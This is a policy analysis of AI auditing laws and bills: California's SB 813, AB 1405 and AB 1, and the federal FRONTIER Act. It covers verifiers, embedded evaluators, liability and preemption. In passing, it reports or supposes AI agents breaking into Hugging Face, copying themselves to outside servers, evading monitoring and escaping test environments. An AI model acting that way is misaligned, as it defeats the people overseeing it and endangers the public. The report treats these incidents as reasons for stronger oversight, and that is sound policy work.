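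Read this way, the law would forbid internal audits of compliance controls. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that, since SB 53 itself relies on developers' internal governance. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, presented it as a law about independent third-party audits. The law more plausibly applies only to auditors who don't work for the developer, so internal auditors can continue without registering. The agency could settle the point through its power to adopt regulations. In any case, an internal audit wouldn't give a developer the independent report that AB 1405 describes. According to a 2025 committee analysis of the bill, internal audits alone were unlikely to keep AI systems from causing harm.

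An outside firm hired to run a developer's internal audit function is in a different position, because it assesses systems on behalf of a third party, its client. If it tests compliance controls, it will apparently have to register and meet the independence rules. Its fee wouldn't disqualify it, but if it takes instructions from the client's managers, it might have a business relationship that impairs its independence.

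The ban on self-review would also prevent a firm that ran a developer's internal audit function in 2029 from evaluating that function in an external audit. Accounting firms may follow their own professional rules on this point, but only for "attestation or assurance engagements", and AB 1405 doesn't specify whether contracted internal audit is one of these.

### From protection against lawsuits to a piece of evidence

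SB 813 originally offered companies a legal defense as well as a mark of quality. It began in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapists' records. In March, McNerney replaced that text with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that the attorney general would designate to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be an affirmative defense, meaning that a defendant who proved it would defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

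According to the bill's findings, lower litigation risk would encourage investment, and legal incentives would draw companies into a voluntary scheme and make them more careful. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, because a company with nothing to gain from certification may not seek it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis called the defense near-total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The analysis also warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers after certification, since knowing about a danger might help prove intent. Certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and the worst penalty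 they faced was losing their designation.

The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already treat compliance with a good safety standard as evidence of care. The group argued that injured people shouldn't lose their claims if the standard turned out to be poor. The critics had the better case, because the defense would have made victims' rights depend on the quality of certifiers that didn't yet exist.

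McNerney retreated in stages, as the versions collected by CalMatters show.

| Version of SB 813 | Who designates the private assessors | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
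| January 2026 | A new state commission | None |
| As signed, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive |

The final clause came from amendments at the July 2026 hearing. In the self-driving case, the family could now sue, and the developer could point to an audit as one sign that it had been careful. Because the clause refers only to whether an audit took place, a developer might cite one that found serious gaps, and the family would need to obtain the report to respond.

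The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, objected that this clause could lead people to expect developers to have audits that are officially voluntary. Under SB 813, failing to meet a standard can't create liability on its own. But a plaintiff could still argue that a careful developer would have commissioned an audit, so the BSA's prediction is reasonable. Supporters of audits may welcome this effect, because the two laws otherwise put little pressure on developers to have one.

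### The objection that state rules fragment the standards

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the BSA's broader complaint that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet, another trade group, pointed to separate plans in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face technically incompatible best practices. An auditor might have to test the same release software twice, against different criteria, with no gain in safety.

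In 2025 the BSA opposed compulsory audits, partly because nothing governed the professional conduct of AI auditors. In 2026 it called a framework for auditors premature. The two positions are compatible if the framework should be national or international, but they leave a state little it could usefully do until such a framework exists.

McNerney replied that independent experts could keep standards up to date as the technology changed. In its 2025 analysis, the committee that Bauer-Kahan chairs responded that developers' tests of their own systems were just as unregulated as outside audits. The committee also named existing audit firms, several of which had developed in response to a New York City law on hiring software. Those firms are weak evidence that anyone can audit a frontier developer, since checking a hiring tool for bias requires different skills.

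Under the amended text, the agency identifies and considers existing safety standards, whereas the commission in earlier drafts would have written its own. The agency must align its criteria with established audit standards and accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, in both cases "to the extent practicable". This should reduce duplication but can't eliminate it for frontier developers, because there is still no settled standard for auditing them with which California could align. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argued that the California model could become a de facto national standard if Congress did nothing.

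Anthropic supported both bills before the final votes and called each a "simple but important step". OpenAI announced its support on the day Newsom signed them, too late to affect the votes. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) had warned the governor against a patchwork of state rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane explained that the company now wants mandatory national requirements and will support state laws until Congress acts. Supporting the California laws placed little burden on the two companies, since neither law obliges them to hire an auditor, but both companies had also endorsed the Illinois bill, which does.

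## The FRONTIER Act: compliance audits and licensed verifiers in a federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have a yearly outside compliance audit, like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier, or IVO, to assess continually whether their safety measures are adequate. These IVOs would be similar to those that California will designate for voluntary use. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026.

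### Two tiers of developers

The bill has the same computing threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, but a different test of company size. The test is based on the revenue and AI development spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. A company enters a tier only if it meets the tier's minimums for both revenue and spending.

| | Compliance audit, section 4(c) | Adequacy assessment, section 5 |
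|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Question | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
| Who does the work | Any competent third party | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
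| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |
| Fees that depend on the result | Forbidden | Left to regulations |

Very large developers need both. The spending test would cover some companies that Illinois leaves out. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years would need a compliance audit under the bill but not in Illinois, where the threshold is $500 million in revenue in a single year. Conversely, a company with $700 million in yearly revenue that spent only $800 million on AI in three years would need an audit only in Illinois.

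A press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, defends the spending test as a way to avoid one-size-fits-all rules and spare smaller companies red tape. The revenue test is harder to justify. A developer that spent $12 billion on models used only for its own research, and earned $4 billion from other products over the same period, would escape the adequacy assessment, even though section 5 expressly covers the risks of internal use. If it earned less than $50 million, it would escape the compliance audit too.

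The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and consider advances in training efficiency, but may only raise them. If a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train became as dangerous as today's largest models, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. This is a serious weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing.

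### The compliance audit

Section 4(c) closely follows Illinois's audit clause. It has the same rules on the auditor's competence and financial interests, and the auditor would likewise assess whether the developer has "substantially complied". Developers would have a year from enactment to hire their first auditor.

A federal audit would be narrower than an Illinois one because the auditor would check compliance with the framework alone. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a federal auditor would have no clear duty to report a false statement about catastrophic risk unless the developer had promised in its framework to make accurate announcements.

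In other respects the bill is stronger. It expressly gives the auditor access to personnel and systems, whereas the Illinois access clause mentions only materials. A violation can cost up to $1 million for each day it continues, so a developer that hired its auditor 30 days late could owe $30 million. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frameworks. These could stop a developer from promising only "appropriate testing", for instance by making it name its tests and the results that would delay a release. But the bill only requires the minimum requirements to address each topic in a framework, so they could be as vague as the frameworks.

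The bill is inconsistent about who sees the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the US attorney general access to a redacted version. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The developer must publish the audit report, so the second clause appears to apply, but a company could argue that the first prevails because it is more specific.

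### Internal controls, internal audit and records

As in Illinois, the compliance auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for implementation" of the framework. Suppose a developer puts a vice president in charge of its biological tests and ties that person's bonus to launching products on time. The auditor could confirm that the vice president has the authority the framework describes and criticize the bonus as a weakness in the controls.

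For a very large developer, an IVO could go further because it assesses whether "governance policies and practices" are adequate. It could find the arrangement unacceptable and recommend moving the tests to someone with no stake in the launch. The developer's later report to the Under Secretary must also include the IVO's finding on whether the developer has followed its framework. The two outside checks therefore overlap, and the bill doesn't stop one firm from doing both.

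The bill gives internal audit no role. As in Illinois, a developer could include or omit an internal audit function when it lists governance practices in its framework. An IVO might recommend that a developer create one. The only "self-audit" in the bill applies to the IVOs, which must check whether their own staff and leaders are independent of the AI industry.

An internal audit function could be useful between the IVO's visits. The developer must give the IVO access to information on request, but has no express duty to volunteer that it has started using a new model internally. An internal audit team with a current register of models could tell the IVO what to ask for. The bill neither requires nor forbids this.

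Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward. But Germer argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events.

The bill would require developers to keep audit and assessment reports for years, but it would not expressly require them to record the reasons for a decision when they make it. If a developer released a model in March despite a worrying test result, an auditor who asked about it in December might have only the managers' recollections to rely on. The auditor could report the missing records as a weakness in the internal controls. The Under Secretary could prevent the problem by requiring release logs in the rules on frameworks.

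### Could an assessor apply the benchmark?

An IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet the bill's definition if they are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

The definition resembles a comparison of expected values. If B is the expected benefit of a model over a year, p the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe in that year, and L the loss if it does, the model passes when

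B > p × L.

Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year, and the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, the loss is $1 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent.

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows how to measure. An assessor who put p at 0.5 percent would calculate an expected loss of $5 billion and pass the model, while one who put it at 4 percent would get $40 billion and fail it. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so there are no past cases to show which assessor was closer. They would have to infer p from tests of the model's abilities, attempts to defeat its safeguards, and guesses about how many people would want to misuse it.

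The benefits are uncertain too. The bill doesn't specify whether to count the developer's profits, the value to customers or the gains to society, or what alternative to compare the model with. If customers could get most of that value from an older and safer model, the new one might add only $2 billion, and the tolerable chance of catastrophe would fall from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. An IVO with expertise in biological weapons may also not know how to forecast economic benefits.

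The formula could give odd results even if every estimate were accurate. If the model in the example became three times as valuable, it could be three times as likely to cause a catastrophe and still pass. The formula also doesn't clearly require cheap safety improvements. A $1 million filter that cut the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce the expected loss from $10 billion to $1 billion. But the model would pass without the filter, because its $20 billion in benefits already exceed the $10 billion expected loss.

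In practice, IVOs would probably replace the formula with more concrete tests. An applicant for a license must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments. Under such a plan, a model might fail if it helps novices plan a biological attack much better than a search engine does, unless the filters around it block nearly all such requests. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this flexibility in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, arguing that licensing assessors is better than writing detailed technical standards into law because best practices and models' abilities change.

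That argument is partly convincing, because any test Congress wrote in 2026 could soon be out of date. But the Under Secretary would then decide how much risk is tolerable by approving or rejecting each applicant's plan. If the Under Secretary approved plans of different strictness, developers could choose the IVO with the easiest tests. The benchmark works for clear cases, such as a model that gives expert help with weapons and has no safeguards. In less clear cases, an IVO's verdict would depend mainly on its approved methods and its own judgment.

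### From an assessment report to an emergency order

The bill sets a tight timetable for each assessment. If an IVO delivered a report on March 1, the latest dates for the next steps would be:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 15 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, to carry out the recommendations |
| March 22 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
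| March 31 | The developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, the key findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
| September 1 | The IVO delivers its next report |

The IVO can report more often than every six months. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an IVO's findings or to follow up a critical safety incident.

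If an IVO determines that one of its earlier findings is no longer valid, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. For example, it might have approved a developer's safeguards in March and learned in May that a new version of the model can get around them. The developer has seven days to respond to the IVO, which then has another seven to judge the response. The developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report.

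The public would see only part of this exchange. Developers would have to publish the regular assessment reports, with redactions, but not the supplemental reports or the IVO's opinion on their corrective actions. Readers might therefore learn that an IVO found a serious weakness but never learn whether it considered the fix adequate.

The government gets much more. The Under Secretary receives the reports directly from the IVO and, like the attorney general, can request the unredacted version and the supporting materials. State attorneys general who opt in can also receive the reports. If any of these officials thinks a developer has redacted too much, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days.

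The bill doesn't expressly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A developer that missed a deadline could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but one that promptly described an inadequate plan would apparently have met its reporting duty. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the licensing rules must include "circumstances mandating corrective action". It's unclear whether this phrase refers to developers or only to IVOs.

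The bill's strongest remedy is for emergencies. If an IVO determines that a model falls short of the benchmark in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the developer can request a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. Violating either order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

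The IVO's referral wouldn't oblige the Secretary to act. But it could matter a great deal, because the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

### What keeps a verifier honest

The developer chooses its IVO and presumably pays it. The compliance-audit clause bans result-based fees, but Section 5 doesn't repeat that ban, and it leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. An applicant for a license must show that it is independent of the AI industry, but once licensed, it will have AI companies as clients. Few companies are likely to meet the $10 billion spending test, so losing one client could badly hurt an IVO, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

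The threat of losing its license pushes the other way. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if:

- its plan is materially misleading, or it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the industry;
- technology makes its methods obsolete;
- it fails to meet its duties under section 5;
- models it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.

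The last ground applies even if the IVO was careful. An IVO can keep its license only by showing that it identified the problem, that it recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. California removed a similar ground from SB 813, so the federal bill is considerably stricter. Because an IVO would lose its license for missing even a rare failure, a cautious one might report every conceivable weakness, making the important ones hard to find.

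The threat works only if someone discovers that a verified model was inadequate. A catastrophe would reveal this too late, but the Under Secretary could discover it earlier by ordering another assessment of the same developer. Much of the pressure on lenient IVOs would therefore depend on how often the Under Secretary ordered these repeat assessments.

Lawsuits would add very little pressure on licensed IVOs, because they would be immune from almost any claim over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A court couldn't find willful misconduct if the IVO had met its duties under the law and the Under Secretary's rules. If a cyberattack caused $5 billion in damage without injuring anyone, the victims couldn't sue the IVO even if it had deliberately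 concealed a failed test. The bill forbids such concealment, but the penalty it provides for an IVO is losing its license.

There is a reasonable case for some protection, because catastrophic losses could far exceed a small evaluator's assets, and few would apply for a license if one mistake could bankrupt them. The immunity also leaves the developer open to lawsuits, unlike the defense in the first version of SB 813. But protection that covers deliberate concealment is more than is needed to attract honest applicants.

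With so little risk of lawsuits, the system would depend on the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates this position. But the official must write the rules for frameworks, license the IVOs and supervise them. The bill provides no money for the licensing work, and developers' registration fees cover only the cost of registration.

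The adequacy assessments could also start late. A very large developer would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity for the work. Licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for the first license. If no applicant qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

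Fathom, which also sponsored California's SB 813, expects the bill to create a competitive market for verifiers. Competition could improve the verifiers' methods and lower their prices. It could also reward leniency, since developers choose their verifiers, and only the Under Secretary's supervision would prevent that.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

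The main outside check in the June draft was a licensed IVO, which every large developer would have hired to verify compliance with its framework and ensure that the framework was adequate, according to a bill summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The IVOs would have reported to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the audits as semi-annual and notes that the draft already protected IVOs from liability. The July bill keeps the IVOs for very large developers and requires only the compliance audit for other large developers. This reduces the demand for scarce specialists, but a developer with $9 billion in AI spending would no longer have an outside judgment of whether its safeguards work.

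The bill's provisions for overriding state law, known as federal preemption, also changed. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and it drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Preemption in the July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws that don't target developers.

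Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the July version for its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions, and called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post critical of the bill, reports that the sponsors' own summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would override. The post calls displacing these laws a bold bet because the federal version might not survive review. The word "new" leaves some room for argument about laws already in force, but if the summary is right, Illinois's audit duty would end.

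The bill's preemption clause has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to write a federal framework. During that year, California and New York might be unable to enforce their framework duties, with no federal duty in their place.

The clause would also reach beyond the federal tiers, because it protects anyone who builds an AI model, whatever the model's size. A state couldn't require audits of dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary couldn't lower the federal threshold to include them. California's AB 1405 has a better chance of surviving because it regulates auditors rather than developers.

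The July bill also drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* considers these the best part of the earlier text, because they covered the whole industry, employees couldn't sign them away, and they had no end date. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, so an employee could use the same channel, but the bill wouldn't stop the employer from firing them.

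The omission also matters for audits, because an auditor who interviews staff depends on their willingness to speak. State whistleblower laws may help somewhat, since retaliation against employees isn't one of the subjects the bill bars states from regulating.

### Support and progress in Congress

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, though not necessarily every duty in section 5. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, announced the endorsement at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes it as the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for third-party assessment. It fits OpenAI's stated preference for national requirements over a patchwork of state rules.

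Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who supports the bill, sought a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill already treats loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours.

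The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI immediately. Saxena (2026) reported the next day in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

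## California's ASSURE Act: evaluators assigned by the state

California's Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would have the state assign embedded evaluators to work inside the largest developers, instead of letting those companies choose who examines them. The bill would revise and rename SB 53, the 2025 act that makes developers publish safety frameworks but doesn't require an outside audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1 on December 7, 2026. It isn't law, and legislators could still change any part of it.

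### From the governor's order to the bill

In September 2026, Governor Newsom issued an executive order in response to alarm over AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom directed agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, the two new laws on private auditors. He also convened four experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws and explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

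The resulting report came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that:

- the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards;
- companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment;
- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
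- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Testing at every stage would catch dangers that a single check before release can miss. A developer may use a new model for months to write code and run experiments before any customer sees it, and the model could escape a test environment during that time. But an outside laboratory could visit to test the model at several points during training, without evaluators being based at the developer's offices.

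Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the more intrusive version, with independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* lists this among his proposals for "pacing the frontier". In November 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that combined such evaluators with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

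The sponsors begin their argument with incident reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that it's unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. The public therefore knows about recent losses of control largely because companies chose to disclose them.

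This is a strong argument for requiring companies to report incidents. If disclosure is voluntary, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the known incidents are most of the total or a small part of it. The direct remedy is a wider duty to report, which AB 1 includes. The case for evaluators also assumes that some companies would overlook or play down incidents even when the law required a report. That's plausible, since the people who decide whether an event counts as an incident work for the company that would suffer from the publicity. An evaluator who saw the same logs could question their decision.

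### Which developers, and what they would have to do

AB 1 would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the bill by a newsletter writer who strongly supports it. The California bill would therefore cover a model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is too few for the Illinois audit.

The lower number is only a temporary fix, because training methods keep improving. If they cut the computing needed to a quarter of the previous year's level each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about twenty months.

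The bill also changes the definition of a "large" developer, the category of companies that are assigned evaluators. A company would qualify by spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, regardless of how much it earns.

| | California now (SB 53) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million in yearly spending on frontier AI research and development |
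| Compulsory outside check | None | Evaluators assigned by the state, for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |

The spending test fits the purpose better, because a company's sales are a poor measure of how dangerous its unreleased models are. A start-up that spends $200 million a year on frontier research and has no product would be exempt from audits in Illinois and under both tiers of the federal FRONTIER Act, but California would assign it evaluators. The spending test's weakness is that companies have some freedom in deciding what to book as frontier research. A company with $105 million in such spending might reclassify $6 million of it as product engineering to fall below the threshold.

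Every developer covered by the incident rules would have to report much faster than under SB 53, which allows 15 days, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A report written within an hour will often be incomplete or wrong, but it could reach the authorities while they can still limit the harm.

Developers would also have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a duty to assess and address severe threats, such as recursive self-improvement. This duty could reduce the problem of vague frameworks in Illinois. If a developer promised only "appropriate testing", an evaluator in California could still ask whether it had assessed and addressed the risk named in the statute. How much this helps will depend on how precisely the final text defines an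 adequate assessment.

### The evaluators and the state's powers

The sponsor of AB 1 describes the evaluators as "state-assigned". This matters because an evaluator who criticized a release wouldn't have to worry that the company would choose someone else the next year, as it could under the Illinois act and the federal bill.

State assignment doesn't settle everything about an evaluator's independence. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't specify who pays the evaluators, which records and models they may see, to whom they report, or how long they stay at one company. Each of these affects how well the scheme would work:

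- Payment matters less once the company can't choose or dismiss the evaluator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, yet its inspectors are federal employees. Direct payment by the developer would be riskier, especially if it could dispute the bill or delay payment.
- Access has to include internal models and the logs of their use. Otherwise an evaluator could sit in the building every day and still know only about released products.
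- An evaluator who reports to the company alone can improve its practices, but the state would remain as dependent on voluntary disclosure as it is now.
- Short assignments reduce the risk of divided loyalty, while longer ones let an evaluator learn how the company really works.

In an emergency, the California Office of Emergency Services could issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one. According to Newsweek, it could also suspend a model's training, use or release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier must find an imminent catastrophic risk before the federal government can issue an emergency order. Bauer-Kahan's summary describes no such precondition, so the state could apparently act on a developer's own incident report or a whistleblower's account.

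An evaluator could make these orders more accurate. Suppose a developer reports that an agent has copied itself to an outside server and that staff have deleted the copy. The emergency office has few specialists who could judge that claim from Sacramento. An evaluator with access to the logs could check for a second copy before the office decided whether to suspend the model.

### A resident evaluator and a yearly auditor

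American regulators have stationed people inside companies for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and federal bank supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. Both arrangements show that a permanent presence can add to periodic audits but can also fail.

The clearest gain is speed. Suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in February and discovers in March that the model has been getting around its monitoring. A yearly auditor who starts the following January would be reading ten-month-old logs, and the company might already have used the model to build its successor. A resident evaluator could raise the problem the same week. The auditor's findings could still help determine whether the company broke its rules, but they would come too late to affect what it did about the problem.

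Resident inspectors can also see more than visiting auditors. Federal rules give nuclear inspectors the same immediate access to a plant as its regular employees and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An auditor who announces a visit and requests test logs sees what the company has prepared, whereas a resident who attends the weekly release meeting might notice that a safety researcher objects every time and that nobody records the objections.

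But inspectors who work on site can still miss or misunderstand a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The resident inspectors had known about clogged filters and acid deposits but hadn't recognized what they meant.

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a derivatives portfolio in 2012, although one federal agency had roughly 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio's results out of its regular reports to that agency. The examiners had also failed to follow up on signs that the bank was breaching its risk limits. AI evaluators could similarly rely on a company's own list of its models or misread a warning sign in a model's behavior.

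The danger most specific to residents is familiarity. People who eat lunch with a team, depend on it for explanations and perhaps hope to join it can come to share its view of what is normal. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its own supervision. Beim found a culture of deference to the banks, and one supervisor recalled seeing it set in within three weeks of starting the job. These examiners were public employees whom the banks couldn't fire, so state assignment alone wouldn't have prevented the problem.

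Regulators try to limit this by rotating inspectors and restricting where they can work next. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits inspectors to seven years at one site, and federal law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after they leave its supervision. Seven years would be far too long at an AI developer, where several generations of models can appear in a year. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and developers pay most of them, which makes the problem worse. A yearly auditor spends less time with the staff but also faces pressure, because it depends on the client for fees.

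Security is the strongest argument against resident evaluators. Someone with continuing access to unreleased models and research plans can leak more than an auditor who visits for six weeks, and is a more attractive target for spies. Evaluators don't need a copy of the weights to test a model, so the company can lower the risk by having them query it through its own systems, which record each request. Rotating evaluators adds to the risk, because each replacement is another person who knows the company's secrets. California can't grant federal security clearances, so it would have to rely on its own background checks or on people who already hold clearances.

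A resident evaluator can't fully replace a yearly auditor, who signs a conclusion about the company's conduct over the full year. A resident may report hundreds of observations without ever judging the company as a whole. In Illinois, the public can also read a redacted version of the auditor's conclusion. If the evaluators' findings stayed confidential, California might respond to dangers faster than Illinois but tell the public less, which would be somewhat at odds with the sponsors' complaint that the public knows too little.

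### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics say laws like this would protect the companies they are meant to control. David Sacks, who also objected to a federal threshold of 10^25 operations, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). They worry that Anthropic and its largest rivals can pay for evaluators and lawyers and withstand delays, while a challenger can't.

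Mowshowitz, who is discussing the California bills rather than Amodei's plan, replies that the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. A company that spends a few million dollars adapting someone else's model would face no evaluators or release delays, and might gain customers from the companies that did.

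The reply works well for small companies but less well for ambitious newcomers. If hosting evaluators cost a developer $5 million a year in staff time and security, that would be 5 percent of the research budget of a company spending $100 million, but only 0.05 percent for one spending $10 billion. The relative burden would be heaviest for companies just above AB 1's spending threshold, which can include start-ups that fall below SB 53's revenue threshold. The state could reduce the burden by assigning one part-time evaluator to a small laboratory and a full team to a large one.

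State assignment gives some protection against capture, because incumbents wouldn't choose their own evaluators. Sacks's charge is also about motives, but a company can support a good rule out of self-interest. A better test is whether evaluators would reduce the risk enough to justify their cost to challengers. Nobody has yet tried a compulsory scheme of this kind at an AI developer, so the answer remains a matter of judgment.

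Individual employees of the large developers have welcomed the bill, though their statements don't commit their companies. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports it based on what he has heard, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support it too.

### Prospects

Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors it with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The same sponsors support Senate Bill 27, which takes up the governor's recommendation on recursive self-improvement. According to Newsweek, SB 27 would require developers to report every month how they divide their computing among research, customers and reducing risk, subject to independent verification. The state could then limit the share that goes to frontier research.

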